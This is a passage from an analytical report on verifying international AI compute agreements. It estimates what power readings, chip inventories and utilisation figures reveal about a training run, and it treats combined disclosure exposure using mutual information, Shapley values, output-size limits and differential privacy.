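- **Compute:** 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **Steps:** 0.5 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.9 million.
- **Training tokens:** 3.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 52 trillion.
- **Batch size:** 52 trillion ÷ 3.9 million ≈ 13 million tokens per step.

None of the inputs contains the batch size. Putting the formulas together shows what the observer needs to find it:

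> batch size ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation ÷ (6 × active parameters × cadence)

If any one of these five quantities is completely unknown, so is the batch size. A cadence of 0.5 a second would fit both the run above and the same model training on 10,000 chips with batches of 1.3 million tokens. The chip count distinguishes the two cases, although it does not reveal the batch size by itself.

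This last formula does not include time. An observer needs the full length of the run to estimate how much data the developer used, but a few minutes of fast power readings could be enough to estimate the batch size. Limiting how long a fast meter runs would therefore protect the amount of data much better than the batch size.

### How errors carry through

The observer has only estimates of utilisation (40%) and active parameters (10¹²). If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, its highest possible value is 1.67 times its lowest. If the parameter estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the highest value is 2.25 times the lowest. Because the formulas only multiply and divide, these factors multiply, so the highest possible result is 3.75 times the lowest.

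| What the observer knows | Training tokens (trillions) | Batch size (millions of tokens) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 30–50%, parameters within a factor of 1.5 | 26–97 | 6.7–25 | 3.75 |
| Utilisation exactly 40%, parameters within a factor of 1.5 | 35–78 | 8.9–20 | 2.25 |
| Utilisation 30–50%, parameters exactly 10¹² | 39–65 | 10–17 | 1.67 |
| Both exactly | 52 | 13 | 1 |

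A record that established the utilisation would narrow the range of training tokens from 26–97 trillion to 35–78 trillion, and one that established the number of active parameters instead would narrow it more. The true value would reach the ends of the ranges only if both errors were at their largest and shifted the estimate in the same direction.

Both input ranges are rather generous to the observer. The factor of 1.5 is close to the median error in Li's test on open models, so about half of the estimates had larger errors. If the observer used Li's 90% range, a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, the result would range from 12 to 207 trillion tokens, which is too wide to be of much use to a competitor. Even the 90% range would overstate the accuracy of Li's method for a mixture-of-experts model, whose active parameters may be a small and unknown share of the total.

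Utilisation can also fall outside the usual range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running on newer Nvidia chips. Using 21% instead of 40% lowers the central estimate for the invented run from 52 to 27 trillion tokens. An outsider applying a rule of thumb from older hardware would therefore overestimate the token count by almost a factor of two.

Even so, the improvement over the baseline can be large. Epoch AI grades the precision of each compute estimate in its database. When it knows the type and number of chips and the training time, and has to assume only the utilisation, it generally expects to be within a factor of 3 of the true compute 90% of the time. When it also has to guess the hardware and duration, as it did from secondhand reports for OpenAI's GPT-4, the margin is a factor of about 31 in each direction. A chip inventory and a dated power record could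 narrow an observer's margin from a factor of about 31 to a factor of 3.

### A test on a published run

Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, provides a test of the method because its developers published nearly everything about it. The model is dense, so all its parameters are active. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), it was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1.1 million steps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the work from the perspective of the supercomputing centre that hosted it. The run lasted about three months and used just over 6 million chip-hours, on chips with the same peak speed as an H100.

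Suppose an observer knew the chip-hours and the parameter count but not the amount of data. At 40% utilisation, the formulas give about 20 trillion tokens, a third too many. The usual range of 30% to 50% gives 15.3 to 25.4 trillion. The true figure lies just below that, because the published numbers imply that average utilisation was slightly under 30%. The method gets the scale right, but an observer who took the range literally would have ruled out the true figure.

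The estimated number of training steps is too high as well. Coles and colleagues report a speed of 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips. With the batches of 16.8 million tokens used later in training, each step takes 5.7 seconds, so 90 days of uninterrupted training would have produced 1.4 million steps. The real run had interruptions, including frequent restarts early on, and an observer would need a detailed power trace to subtract the lost time.

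Dividing the 20 trillion tokens by the 1.4 million steps gives a batch of about 15 million tokens. The actual average was 13.6 million. The estimate is close partly by luck, because the two overestimates offset each other. The test is also easier than a real case would be, since the parameter count is exact and the cadence comes from published speeds rather than a meter.

A competitor might be more interested in a change during the run that the average does not show. The Apertus team started with batches of 8.4 million tokens and doubled them after 4.4 trillion tokens, because larger batches help late in training and use the hardware more efficiently. It doubled the number of chips at the same time. Twice the work on twice the chips takes about as long, so the cadence would hardly have changed, but the run's power draw would have roughly doubled. An observer with only the cadence would have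 missed the change, and one with only the total power would have seen an expansion without knowing its purpose. An observer with both, and a reason to think that the model was the same, could have inferred that the batch size had doubled.

Such an inference has some value because developers use very different batch sizes. The largest tests in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used batches of about 100 million tokens, six times Apertus's largest. An observer with no data on a particular run would have to consider at least that whole range.

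### Where the formulas fail

When a developer uses reinforcement learning, the total amount of computing is no longer a reliable guide to the amount of training data. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training favours the behaviour that scored well. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, can take a great deal of computing that the second formula doesn't include. If half the operations in the invented run had gone into rollouts and other work outside the main training stage, that stage would have used 26 trillion tokens instead of 52 trillion.

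Utilisation becomes ambiguous too. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, reports utilisation for the training chips alone. The figure includes the time those chips spend waiting for rollouts but leaves out the chips that produce the rollouts and the operations they perform. An observer who combined such a figure with the whole site's chip count in the first formula would get a meaningless answer. Waiting also lengthens each step, so a slower cadence need not mean a larger batch or a bigger model.

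Sites that run several jobs cause a different error. The Swiss centre's supercomputer, Alps, contains 10,752 chips of the type that trained Apertus, and its staff can move them between groups of users. An observer who assumed that all of them had worked on the model for 90 days at 40% utilisation would estimate 79 trillion tokens, five times the true figure. Figures for a single project can mislead in the same way. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, states that the centre allocated 9 million chip-hours to the project, but the logged training runs account for only about 2 million. The logs are incomplete, but much of the difference went to things like experiments, evaluation and reserved time when chips sat idle.

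One training job may also occupy several sites, in which case an inventory of any one site would understate the chips involved. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study written for grid operators, explains that every site working on the same job follows the same cycle of computing and synchronising. An observer who compared power readings from two sites might recognise the shared cycle and add their chip counts together, which neither site's readings would allow alone.

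Not every rhythm in the power draw corresponds to a training step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that a training load can have two rhythms at once, with fast swings of 5 to 30 a second inside each slow cycle. An observer of the invented run who mistook swings of 5 a second for the cadence would calculate a batch size of 1.3 million tokens, a tenth of the right answer. Power also drops when the system saves a copy of the model, restarts or runs into a fault, which may happen every few minutes according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings. A chip's own power controls can add another rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues measured one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second on a single Nvidia A100, close to the cadence in the example, although they expect it to fade relative to the training signal on a large cluster.

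An assessor can account for these problems by adding an unknown to the calculation for each one. For example, if the main training stage used between half and all of a site's computing, the range of 26 to 97 trillion tokens widens to 13 to 97 trillion. A record of which job ran on which chips would remove that extra uncertainty. Running many jobs at one site therefore gives a prover some protection, but the prover loses it if another part of the agreement requires a breakdown by job.

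### How far power readings limit the amount of computing

The calculations so far assume that the prover runs its chips in an ordinary way. A verifier can't assume this, because the prover may be trying to mislead it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much undeclared computing a power meter can rule out in that case. The energy used per operation varies with conditions that the meter doesn't measure, so many different amounts of computing could produce the same power trace.

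They derive an upper limit on the undeclared work and calculate it from measurements on A100 chips. They express the limit as a multiple of the work the machine could do at full speed over the same period in the number format the prover has declared. (A number format is the way a chip stores the numbers it calculates with.) When the verifier has the power readings and has confirmed the declared format, the limit is 1.16, so the readings can't rule out undeclared work somewhat greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. That much undeclared work may not be achievable, because the limit combines the worst values of several quantities that might not occur together.

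Adding information brings the limit down to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity. The verifier gets there by combining three additions:

- **Re-running the declared work.** The verifier repeats the work on its own hardware to measure the energy it needs, and knows the conditions, such as clock speed, under which the prover's chips ran.
- **Restricting the kind of undeclared work.** The calculation considers only work that costs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads that the researchers measured.
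- **Narrowing the overhead.** The verifier treats the power that a chip uses apart from computing as that of a chip already in use, not one that has just come on.

Only part of this is possible now. Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably in the way the calculation requires. The second addition is an assumption about the prover, which the verifier cannot measure. They also assumed, without testing it on other hardware, that the energy cost on the verifier's chips would be close to the cost on the prover's. Their energy figures come from the chips' own counters instead of an outside meter, and they have no version of the limit for a whole data centre. The figure of 0.059 therefore comes from a favourable case study, and nobody should write it into an agreement as what a meter can deliver.

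Data that improve verification can also improve an observer's estimates, so what the verifier had to learn matters when assessing exposure. To re-run declared work, the verifier or someone entrusted with the task must have the code and the data, and anyone who has those can read the batch size directly. Even a less revealing summary, such as a confirmed total of operations, would fix the utilisation in the invented run and narrow the observer's estimate from 26–97 to 35–78 trillion tokens.

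The effect depends on the kind of data. A direct reading of the chips' overhead power would tighten the verifier's limit but wouldn't change the token estimate, because overhead isn't in any of the formulas used to calculate it. When two additions would help the verifier about equally, the assessor can run the observer's calculation with each and choose the one that narrows the estimate less.

The verifier needs a limit that holds even if the prover is dishonest, while a rival company studying a compliant prover can usually assume normal training and accept being wrong now and then. The same power readings may therefore be too weak to prove compliance but still good enough to inform a competitor's guess, so the figure of 1.16 does not show that power data are harmless.

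### Staff records, test scores and repeated reports

Staffing records can help an observer decide which formula applies. If a developer's reinforcement learning team had tripled in a year while its data team stayed the same size, an observer would assign more of the site's computing to rollouts and less to the main training stage. An engineer's answer in an interview could settle the question. Test scores can be used to estimate training compute. Epoch AI fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses them to find how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. Suppose that this gave 6 × 10²⁶ operations for the model in the invented run. The site's records show about half of that, so the observer would conclude that the developer's training was roughly twice as efficient as that of the comparison models. The estimate would be loose. Epoch AI warns that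 scores are less predictable when models differ in data and training methods.

A series of reports reveals more than a single one, partly because random meter errors average out over time, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. In their earlier facility-meter study, the training runs that were hardest to detect went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings caught at least 87% of them. More reports do not correct a wrong assumption, though. An observer who wrongly believes that utilisation is 40% will be wrong by the same factor every month.

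That kind of constant error matters much less when the observer compares one report with the next. Suppose a second report on the invented run showed the same model training at the same cadence on twice as many chips. If utilisation and parameter count hadn't changed much, the batch size must have roughly doubled, whatever their true values were. The observer might be unsure of the batch size by a factor of nearly four and still be confident that it had roughly doubled, much as in the Apertus case. For a competitor trying to learn a training recipe, knowing when a developer changed something may be more useful than knowing an exact value.

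Power readings taken over time can also reveal regular events. The Apertus team saved a copy of its model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at the speed given above. It chose the interval with a standard formula that balances the time spent saving against the expected time between failures. If power dipped briefly during each save and the dips showed up in the record, an observer could measure the interval between them, which a single reading would not reveal. An observer who also knew the formula and could estimate how long each save took could then work out how often the developer expected its machines to fail.

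## Checking whether a ranking of single measures still holds

An observer could work out the invented run's batch size by combining several records, most of which revealed almost nothing about it alone. Anyone who had scored those records separately would have judged most of them safe to disclose. Researchers have published several ratings of verification measures, and nearly all of them score each measure separately. These ratings are useful for choosing what to build, but an assessor who wants to limit exposure has to know what they rate and whether the ranking still holds when the measures are used together.

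### What the existing ratings measure

Most of these rankings rate how ready each measure is to use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) graded ten ways of finding unauthorised training runs and data centres by how much research each still needed. Methods that governments already used for other purposes, such as whistleblower schemes, customs data and financial intelligence, came first. Inspections and energy monitoring were in the middle. Tracking chips' locations and building chips that report their own misuse came last, because the hardware still needed to be developed.

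In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari also rates how well each one suits four settings, including a treaty with its own inspectorate. Several of the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, are among the least developed. Ansari based the grades on a personal reading of the literature and did not survey experts. Scher and Thiergart also estimate feasibility and development time for each of their building blocks. They estimate that a chip registry would take less than a year to develop, and that a system that locates chips by how fast they answer a signal would take two to four years.

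None of this concerns exposure. A chip registry is among the easiest measures to set up, and it gives away a country's computing capacity.

The closest thing to a ranking by sensitivity is in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which labels ten ways of checking on exported chips by the access each requires. It labels on-site inspections "Invasive", four other methods "Relatively Invasive" and the remaining five "Not Invasive". Scher also considers privacy concerns when ranking 28 mechanisms by priority, but combines them with effort and effectiveness in one informal judgement, so readers can't tell how much privacy affected the ranking.

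*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores whole treaties, using data on 31 arms control agreements. The work was done at a research sprint held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. Its "verification intensity" score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six factors, with the most weight on the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scores 58.69, while the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, scores 13.82. Because the number of mechanisms is a simple count, a treaty gets the same credit for five mechanisms whether or not their records fit together.

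These researchers do consider combinations of measures, but mainly as a way of catching violators. For each method, Wasil and colleagues list others that can be used with it. If an area's power use looks suspicious, for example, customs data can show whether anyone there has been importing high-performance computers. Ansari grades power monitoring separately for detecting large loads, which it can do now, and for identifying AI training specifically, which it can do only later and with the help of other signals. These researchers therefore take accompanying measures into account when they judge how useful a measure is, but not when they judge how sensitive it is. Baker and colleagues come closest to naming the problem. They find little clarity about how to combine mechanisms so that they "reinforce weak points rather than create new vulnerabilities".

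Three of the export-control methods that Avellar and Grunewald label "Not Invasive" are checks of export documents, checks of a customer's identity, and a location check that times a chip's replies to servers in known places. The documents give the number of chips and the buyer. The identity check collects the owners' names, the intended use and the addresses of the facilities. The location check shows roughly where the installed chips are. Under the proposal, exporters would upload their customer reports to an online platform run by the US export-control agency, which would match them with licences and shipment records. That should help to catch smugglers, but an observer who obtained the platform's contents and the location records could see who runs how much computing, where, and for what declared purpose. The labels are still correct, because they describe how much access each check needs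 and not what somebody could learn from the results.

### Measuring what a second record adds

Information theory can measure exposure in bits, including the exposure from combinations of disclosures. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose one of four sites does military work and an observer considers all four equally likely. The observer's uncertainty is two bits, because two such questions would identify the site. A record that rules out two of the sites removes one bit.

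The mutual information between a secret S and a record A, written I(S;A), is the number of bits by which seeing A reduces an observer's uncertainty about S, averaged over everything that A might turn out to show. For two records, A and B, the chain rule holds:

> I(S;A,B) = I(S;A) + I(S;B|A)

The left side is what the two records reveal together. The right side is what A reveals alone, plus what B adds for someone who already has A (the vertical bar means "given"). That last term is B's marginal exposure, in bits. The total is the same if an observer starts with B and adds A.

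A and B are synergistic if B reveals more about S once A is known than it does alone, so that the total exceeds the sum of their single scores. They are redundant if B reveals less once A is known, which puts the total below that sum. A list of single scores contains I(S;A) and I(S;B) but not I(S;B|A), which is what B adds once A is known, so nobody can tell from the list whether the pair is synergistic or redundant.

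### A ranking that reverses

Let the secret be two random bits, such as 10, with all four possibilities equally likely. There are four measures:

- **A** reveals the first bit.
- **B** also reveals the first bit.
- **C** reveals both bits after scrambling them with a random two-bit key.
- **D** reveals the key.

The scrambling flips each bit of the secret wherever the key has a 1. If the secret is 10 and the key is 11, C shows 01. An observer who sees only 01 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the four possible secrets would produce it under one of the four equally likely keys. D shows the key, 11, which is independent of the secret. An observer who sees both can flip the bits back and read 10.

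| Package | Sum of single scores (bits) | Revealed together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 0 | 2 |
| A or B with C or D | 1 | 1 |

If a negotiator had to accept two of the four measures and chose the two with the lowest scores, they would take C and D and give away the entire secret. A and B, which have the highest scores, would together reveal only half of it. Scoring the measures more carefully wouldn't help, since C and D each reveal nothing alone and their scores of zero are correct. The mistake is adding individual scores to judge what two measures reveal together.

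### How closely chip counts and utilisation resemble the example

Real records rarely hide a secret so perfectly. Suppose the secret is the total amount of computing in a training run, and the observer already knows the chip type and how long the run lasted. The developer used 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 chips and ran them at 20% or 40% of full speed. The observer considers all eight combinations equally likely.

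The total depends on the product of the two numbers, so it has only five possible values, equivalent to 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 or 80,000 chips at full speed. Each of the middle three can be produced in two ways. For example, 50,000 chips at 40% and 100,000 at 20% are both equivalent to 20,000 at full speed. The observer's uncertainty about the total is 2.25 bits.

A chip inventory leaves two equally likely totals, or one bit of uncertainty, so alone it reveals 1.25 bits. A utilisation figure leaves four equally likely totals, or two bits of uncertainty, so alone it reveals only 0.25 bits. If an observer could work out the exact number of chips from a third record, a reading of the site's peak power, that reading would contain the same information as the inventory.

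| Record | Revealed alone (bits) | Added after the chip inventory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power reading | 1.25 | 0 |
| Utilisation | 0.25 | 1 |

The power reading looks five times as revealing as the utilisation figure when each is scored alone. This ranking reverses once the agreement also includes the inventory. The power reading then adds nothing, because it is redundant with the inventory. The utilisation figure has synergy with the inventory, meaning it reveals more in combination than alone, and it supplies the rest of the answer.

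This case only partly resembles C and D, because the chip count alone reveals more than half of what there is to know, whereas C alone reveals none of it. An observer also starts with a fair idea of utilisation, usually within a narrower range than the twofold gap assumed here. The better the observer can guess this "key", the less disclosing it reveals.

Other records are closer to the extreme case. An observer learns very little from the iteration cadence alone, but nobody can calculate the batch size without it. Code access may work much like D. Scher and Thiergart expect that a verifier would struggle to classify a chip's work from power readings if a state were trying to mislead it. They think temporary access to the code could make the task feasible by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples to learn from. An observer who kept those examples could still interpret power records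 after the access ended, at least until the developer changed its software. This is a judgement about what might work, though. Nobody appears to have measured mutual information for a real set of verification records, so it is not known how common strong synergy is.

### Scoring each measure against a package

The repair is to score each candidate by its marginal exposure. The assessor names the secret, states the baseline, lists the measures already in the package, and then works out what the candidate would add. In the example with two random bits, an observer who starts with no other information gains the following:

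| Already in the package | A adds | B adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| A and C | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | – | – |

D can add anything from nothing to the whole secret, depending on which other measures are disclosed with it. This method would have stopped the negotiator at the second step. The negotiator would have accepted C first because it looks harmless, and then seen that adding D reveals the full two bits.

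The baseline affects the scores in the same way as the package does. If a spy had already stolen the key, C would reveal two bits even in an otherwise empty package. An observer's prior knowledge can reduce the harm from disclosing a redundant record, but it can increase the harm from disclosing a synergistic one. In the computing example, satellite images good enough to count the chips would raise the marginal exposure of a utilisation figure from 0.25 bits to 1, even if the agreement stayed the same. Marginal scores therefore go out of date when public knowledge improves, so an assessor should date them.

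Marginal exposures also depend on the order in which measures are added. If C is added first, all the exposure from combining C and D is attributed to D, and vice versa. A party that wanted a particular measure could propose it early, while it still looked harmless. The Shapley value removes this advantage by averaging a measure's marginal exposure over every possible order.

The four measures can be arranged in 24 orders. A adds one bit in the six orders where it comes first and in the four where it comes second after C or D. In the rest it adds nothing, because B has already revealed the same bit or C and D together have revealed everything. A's value is therefore 10 ÷ 24, or about 0.42 bits, and B's is the same. C adds something only when D comes before it. It adds two bits in the two orders where D comes first and C second, and one bit in the ten where A or B also comes before it, for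 a total of 14 bits. C's value is therefore 14 ÷ 24, or about 0.58 bits, and D's is the same. The four values add up to two bits, which is the whole secret. C and D, which scored zero on their own, now rank above A and B, which scored one.

The Shapley value can also mislead, because it averages over packages that nobody intends to adopt. If the parties have permanently ruled out D, C reveals nothing, whatever its Shapley value. Marginal exposure is more useful when an assessor has to decide whether to add the next measure to a known package. The Shapley value is more useful earlier, when negotiators haven't settled the order or the final list and want to know which measures to put the most effort into protecting.

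Both methods take more work as the number of measures grows, since each new measure doubles the number of possible packages. The ten methods of Wasil and colleagues can form 1,024 packages, Ansari's 20 mechanisms about a million, and Scher's 28 about 268 million. An exact Shapley value requires a figure for every package, and each figure requires a judgement about what an observer could infer, as in the invented training run. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives a reasonable approximation. Scoring only the next step takes even less work. Building a package from Scher's 28 candidates, and rescoring the remaining ones after each choice, would take at most 406 scores.

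Checking only the 378 pairs among 28 measures can miss secrets that an observer learns only by combining three or more records. For example, working out the batch size of the invented run required five quantities. A check of pairs would have missed this unless the baseline supplied the other three.

### When a simple ranking is good enough

Simple rankings take little effort to produce, and a negotiator can dispute the label "Invasive" without first agreeing on a probability for every possible chip count. Marginal scores need a stated baseline of what a rival probably already knows. A state may not know this, or may not want the other side to see that it does. The scores may also look more exact than the guesses behind them. Wan and colleagues handle a similar problem sensibly by letting users change the weights in their score and see how the treaties' ranking shifts. An assessor could likewise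 try two or three plausible baselines and check whether the order changes.

In some cases the order wouldn't change much, such as when a single measure dominates. Anyone with a model's weights can read off its parameter count, depth and hidden dimension, so prices, response times and test scores add nothing about those secrets. The parties are therefore right to rank access to the weights first and spend most of their effort on protecting it, but only for those secrets. The weights don't contain the batch size or reveal how many chips a country owns.

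A simple ranking is also fairly safe when the measures are mostly redundant. Inventories, shipment records and peak power readings, for example, all bear mainly on computing capacity. For such records, the sum of the single scores overstates what an observer learns from the package, so a low sum means low exposure. The order can still be wrong, as it was for the power reading once the inventory was in place, but a record that reveals little on its own also adds little to the others. The risk is that the prover will refuse a measure that would have revealed nothing new.

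To find out which case applies, an assessor can go through three steps for each secret:

1. **Look for a dominant measure.** If one measure would reveal nearly the whole secret, decide on that one first. If it goes in, the others hardly matter for this secret.
2. **Look for a possible key.** Take each remaining measure and imagine someone who already knows the secret. Would the rest of the package, together with public information, help that person to predict what this measure will show? If not, the measure can't add more than its single score, and the simple ranking is safe for it.
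3. **Calculate only where needed.** If the answer is yes, work out the measure's marginal exposure against the whole package and the stated baseline.

The second step works because synergy needs a link between the records beyond the secret. C and D have such a link, because someone who knows that the secret is 10 and sees 01 in C can deduce that the key is 11. A no rules out synergy, but a yes doesn't prove it, since redundant records can be linked too. For the parameter count, a factual test score and the size of the weights file probably get a no, because someone who knew the count would learn little about one from the other. For total computing, utilisation gets a yes, because anyone who knew the total, the chip count and the running time could calculate it. An assessor who finds a utilisation figure marked as harmless should therefore check whether the package also contains a chip inventory.

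## Measuring the total exposure and setting a limit on it

Marginal scores help an assessor decide which measure to add next, but each score depends on a judgement about what an observer could infer. A state that opens its data centres to a rival will want a limit on the whole package that still holds if that judgement is wrong. It could limit how much data anyone releases, add random noise under a rule called differential privacy, or give the package to a team of analysts and see what they can infer. The first two methods come with proofs, but the proofs cover less than a negotiator might hope. The analysts can look for any secret that someone can name, but their failure to find it proves little.

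### Limiting the size of the output

Data can't reveal more about a secret than they contain. A release with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a verdict, a pass or fail answer released in place of the measurements behind it, carries at most one. In the notation for mutual information, with S for the secret, R for the release and B for everything the observer already knows:

> I(S;R|B) ≤ log₂ N

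B doesn't appear on the right side, so the limit is the same whether the observer knows nothing or has satellites, spies and a stolen database. The limit therefore also covers synergy. Record D, the two-bit key that scored zero on its own in the earlier example, would have counted as two bits from the start.

Suppose an agreement releases a weekly yes-or-no verdict for each of ten sites. A year of verdicts carries at most 520 bits. A power meter at just one site, taking 20 readings a second at 12 bits each, produces about 7.6 billion bits a year.

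The verdicts will usually reveal much less than 520 bits. If each has a 0.99 probability of being a pass, a pass reveals only 0.014 bits because readers expect it, while a failure reveals 6.6 bits. The average is about 0.08 bits per verdict, or 42 bits a year, but a year with 20 failures would reveal about 140 bits.

An agreement could use either the ceiling or the average. *Market tallies* (2026), a study of how little a market's organiser has to announce for trade to be efficient, makes the same distinction. Calculating the expected information requires probabilities, while counting the possible announcements does not, and the two methods can favour different announcements. The ceiling is the safer choice for a treaty because the parties are unlikely to agree on how often a site will fail.

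Every useful verdict adds to the total exposure. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) derives a minimum for a scheme that checks whether a person wrote a document. If the verifier considers honesty and forgery equally likely, honest work always passes, and 5.8% of forgeries pass, each verdict must reveal at least 0.81 bits about the evidence. A plain accept or reject reveals one bit, which is already close to that minimum.

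The number of bits doesn't measure what the data are worth. If an observer knows a run's batch size only to within a hundredfold range, five bits are enough to find it to within 10%. Two bits were enough to identify the military site among four. In principle, 520 bits could carry all of these answers many times over. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters come to 1.6 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so even a year of the power trace could carry less than 0.5% of them. A size limit therefore protects weights and training data very well. Ordinary verdicts probably reveal almost nothing about a batch size, but a size limit can't rule out the loss of a secret that small unless the parties release only a handful of verdicts.

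### What counts as output

The limit holds only if the parties count everything an observer can see that might vary with the secret. If each verdict can arrive in any hour of a given day, or not at all, it has 49 possible values instead of two, and the yearly ceiling rises from 520 bits to about 2,900. If every verdict is due at a fixed time, a missing one is a third possible value, and the ceiling is 824 bits.

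*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret system meets a public specification. It notes that the time needed to produce a certificate may depend on the system, so that time could reveal something about it. Publishing certificates at fixed times easily prevents this leak. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Outages are harder to hide because the verifier needs to know that a meter has stopped.

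The wording of a rule can also reveal information. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* points out that a public specification might fit only one possible system, in which case anybody could reconstruct the system however good the cryptography was. An agreement that sets a power limit for one site to fit the work done there has a milder form of this problem. Rules that apply to every site avoid it.

A count of the output is valid even if someone hides a message in the reports, for example by choosing between two equally acceptable answers, but it has to cover the whole series of reports. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that small disclosures in each round of an exchange between AI systems and a judge can add up in proportion to the number of rounds.

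Designers of nuclear verification systems have a practical reason to prefer small outputs. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that an energy spectrum taken from a warhead contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. The proposed design therefore reports only two kinds of count instead of a spectrum. A fast power trace from a data centre presents the same difficulty, because nobody can list everything a future analyst might extract from 7.6 billion bits.

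A size limit also assumes that the verifier sees nothing except the output. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to ensure this by convincing a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. But Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this is impossible for some checks that rely on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or an expert's opinion. In a simplified version of their argument, the secret is the structure of a molecule, and the verifier can't get a test result from the laboratory without submitting that structure. Allowing the verifier much more time doesn't help. The problem goes away if the source signs its answers digitally, because the verifier can then trust a result without repeating the test. This is a good reason to want power meters that sign their readings, although the verifier must then trust whoever holds the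 signing key.

### Records that outlive their context

Limiting the size of a stored record caps what an observer can learn from it, but how much the observer actually learns may depend on facts that emerge later. *The Privacy Cost of Writing an Audit Receipt* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calculates the privacy loss in a small example. An event is one of three possible facts. A recorder writes a permanent public receipt and keeps one private bit, and an auditor who has both must be able to recover the fact exactly. Later, a review reveals that the fact was one of a particular pair.

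Without the receipt, an observer who hears the announcement guesses correctly half the time. Even the best possible receipt raises that chance to three in four, because the recorder had to write it before knowing the pair. A recorder who knew the pair in advance could have written a receipt that didn't help the observer at all.

Designing the receipts as a package reduces the loss. Suppose there are eight such events. An observer without receipts would guess all eight correctly about 0.4% of the time. Eight receipts designed separately raise this to 10%. If the recorder designs them together and the auditor can use all eight private bits jointly, the figure is about 3% at best. Both designs keep the same number of bits private, so the improvement comes entirely from the joint design. These results cover small, idealised sets of facts, and no one has calculated the equivalent for power or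 staffing records. They suggest that an agreement should avoid creating permanent records before anyone knows what question those records will be used to answer.

### Adding noise under differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

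> Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the protection fails, such as one in a million. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, one person's presence in the data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The usual way to meet this condition for a count is to add random noise. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. One person changes a headcount by one, so at ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. An observer who thought it 50% likely that a named engineer worked at the site could be at most 52.5% sure after reading the report. This limit holds whatever the observer knew about the rest of the staff, as long as the engineer's presence was not evidence of who else worked there.

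Each further report weakens the protection, and composition rules give the total. The basic rule adds up the epsilons. The advanced rule gives a lower total for long series, in return for a small δ:

> basic total = k × ε
>
> advanced total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Here k is the number of reports. The table uses ε = 0.1 for each report and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the advanced rule.

| Weekly reports | Basic total | Advanced total |
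|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 52 (one year) | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 260 (five years) | 26.0 | 11.2 |

Both rules are valid, so the parties can use whichever gives the lower figure. With these settings, that is the advanced rule from the 35th report onward. A total of 4.3 is still weak protection because, apart from the one-in-a-million allowance, it would let the observer who started at even odds become almost 99% sure about the engineer. To bring the year's total down to 1, the site would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 55 people to every headcount. That much noise would be tolerable for a company with 5,000 employees, but it would make the figure for a team of 30 meaningless.

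Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that adding less noise fails to protect private data when there are many counts, even if each count looks harmless on its own. Their database holds one private bit for each person, such as whether each of 1,000 employees works on a restricted project. An observer can ask how many people in any group of employees work on the project, and each answer may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, say 10.

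An observer who has answers for every possible group can search for a list of 1,000 bits that fits all of them to within 10. Any such list must be close to the truth. One of the groups consists of the employees who work on the project but whom the list leaves out. The true count for this group is its full size and the count from the list is zero, yet both are within 10 of the same answer, so the group has at most 20 members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly includes at most 20 people, so it is right about at least 960 of the 1,000.

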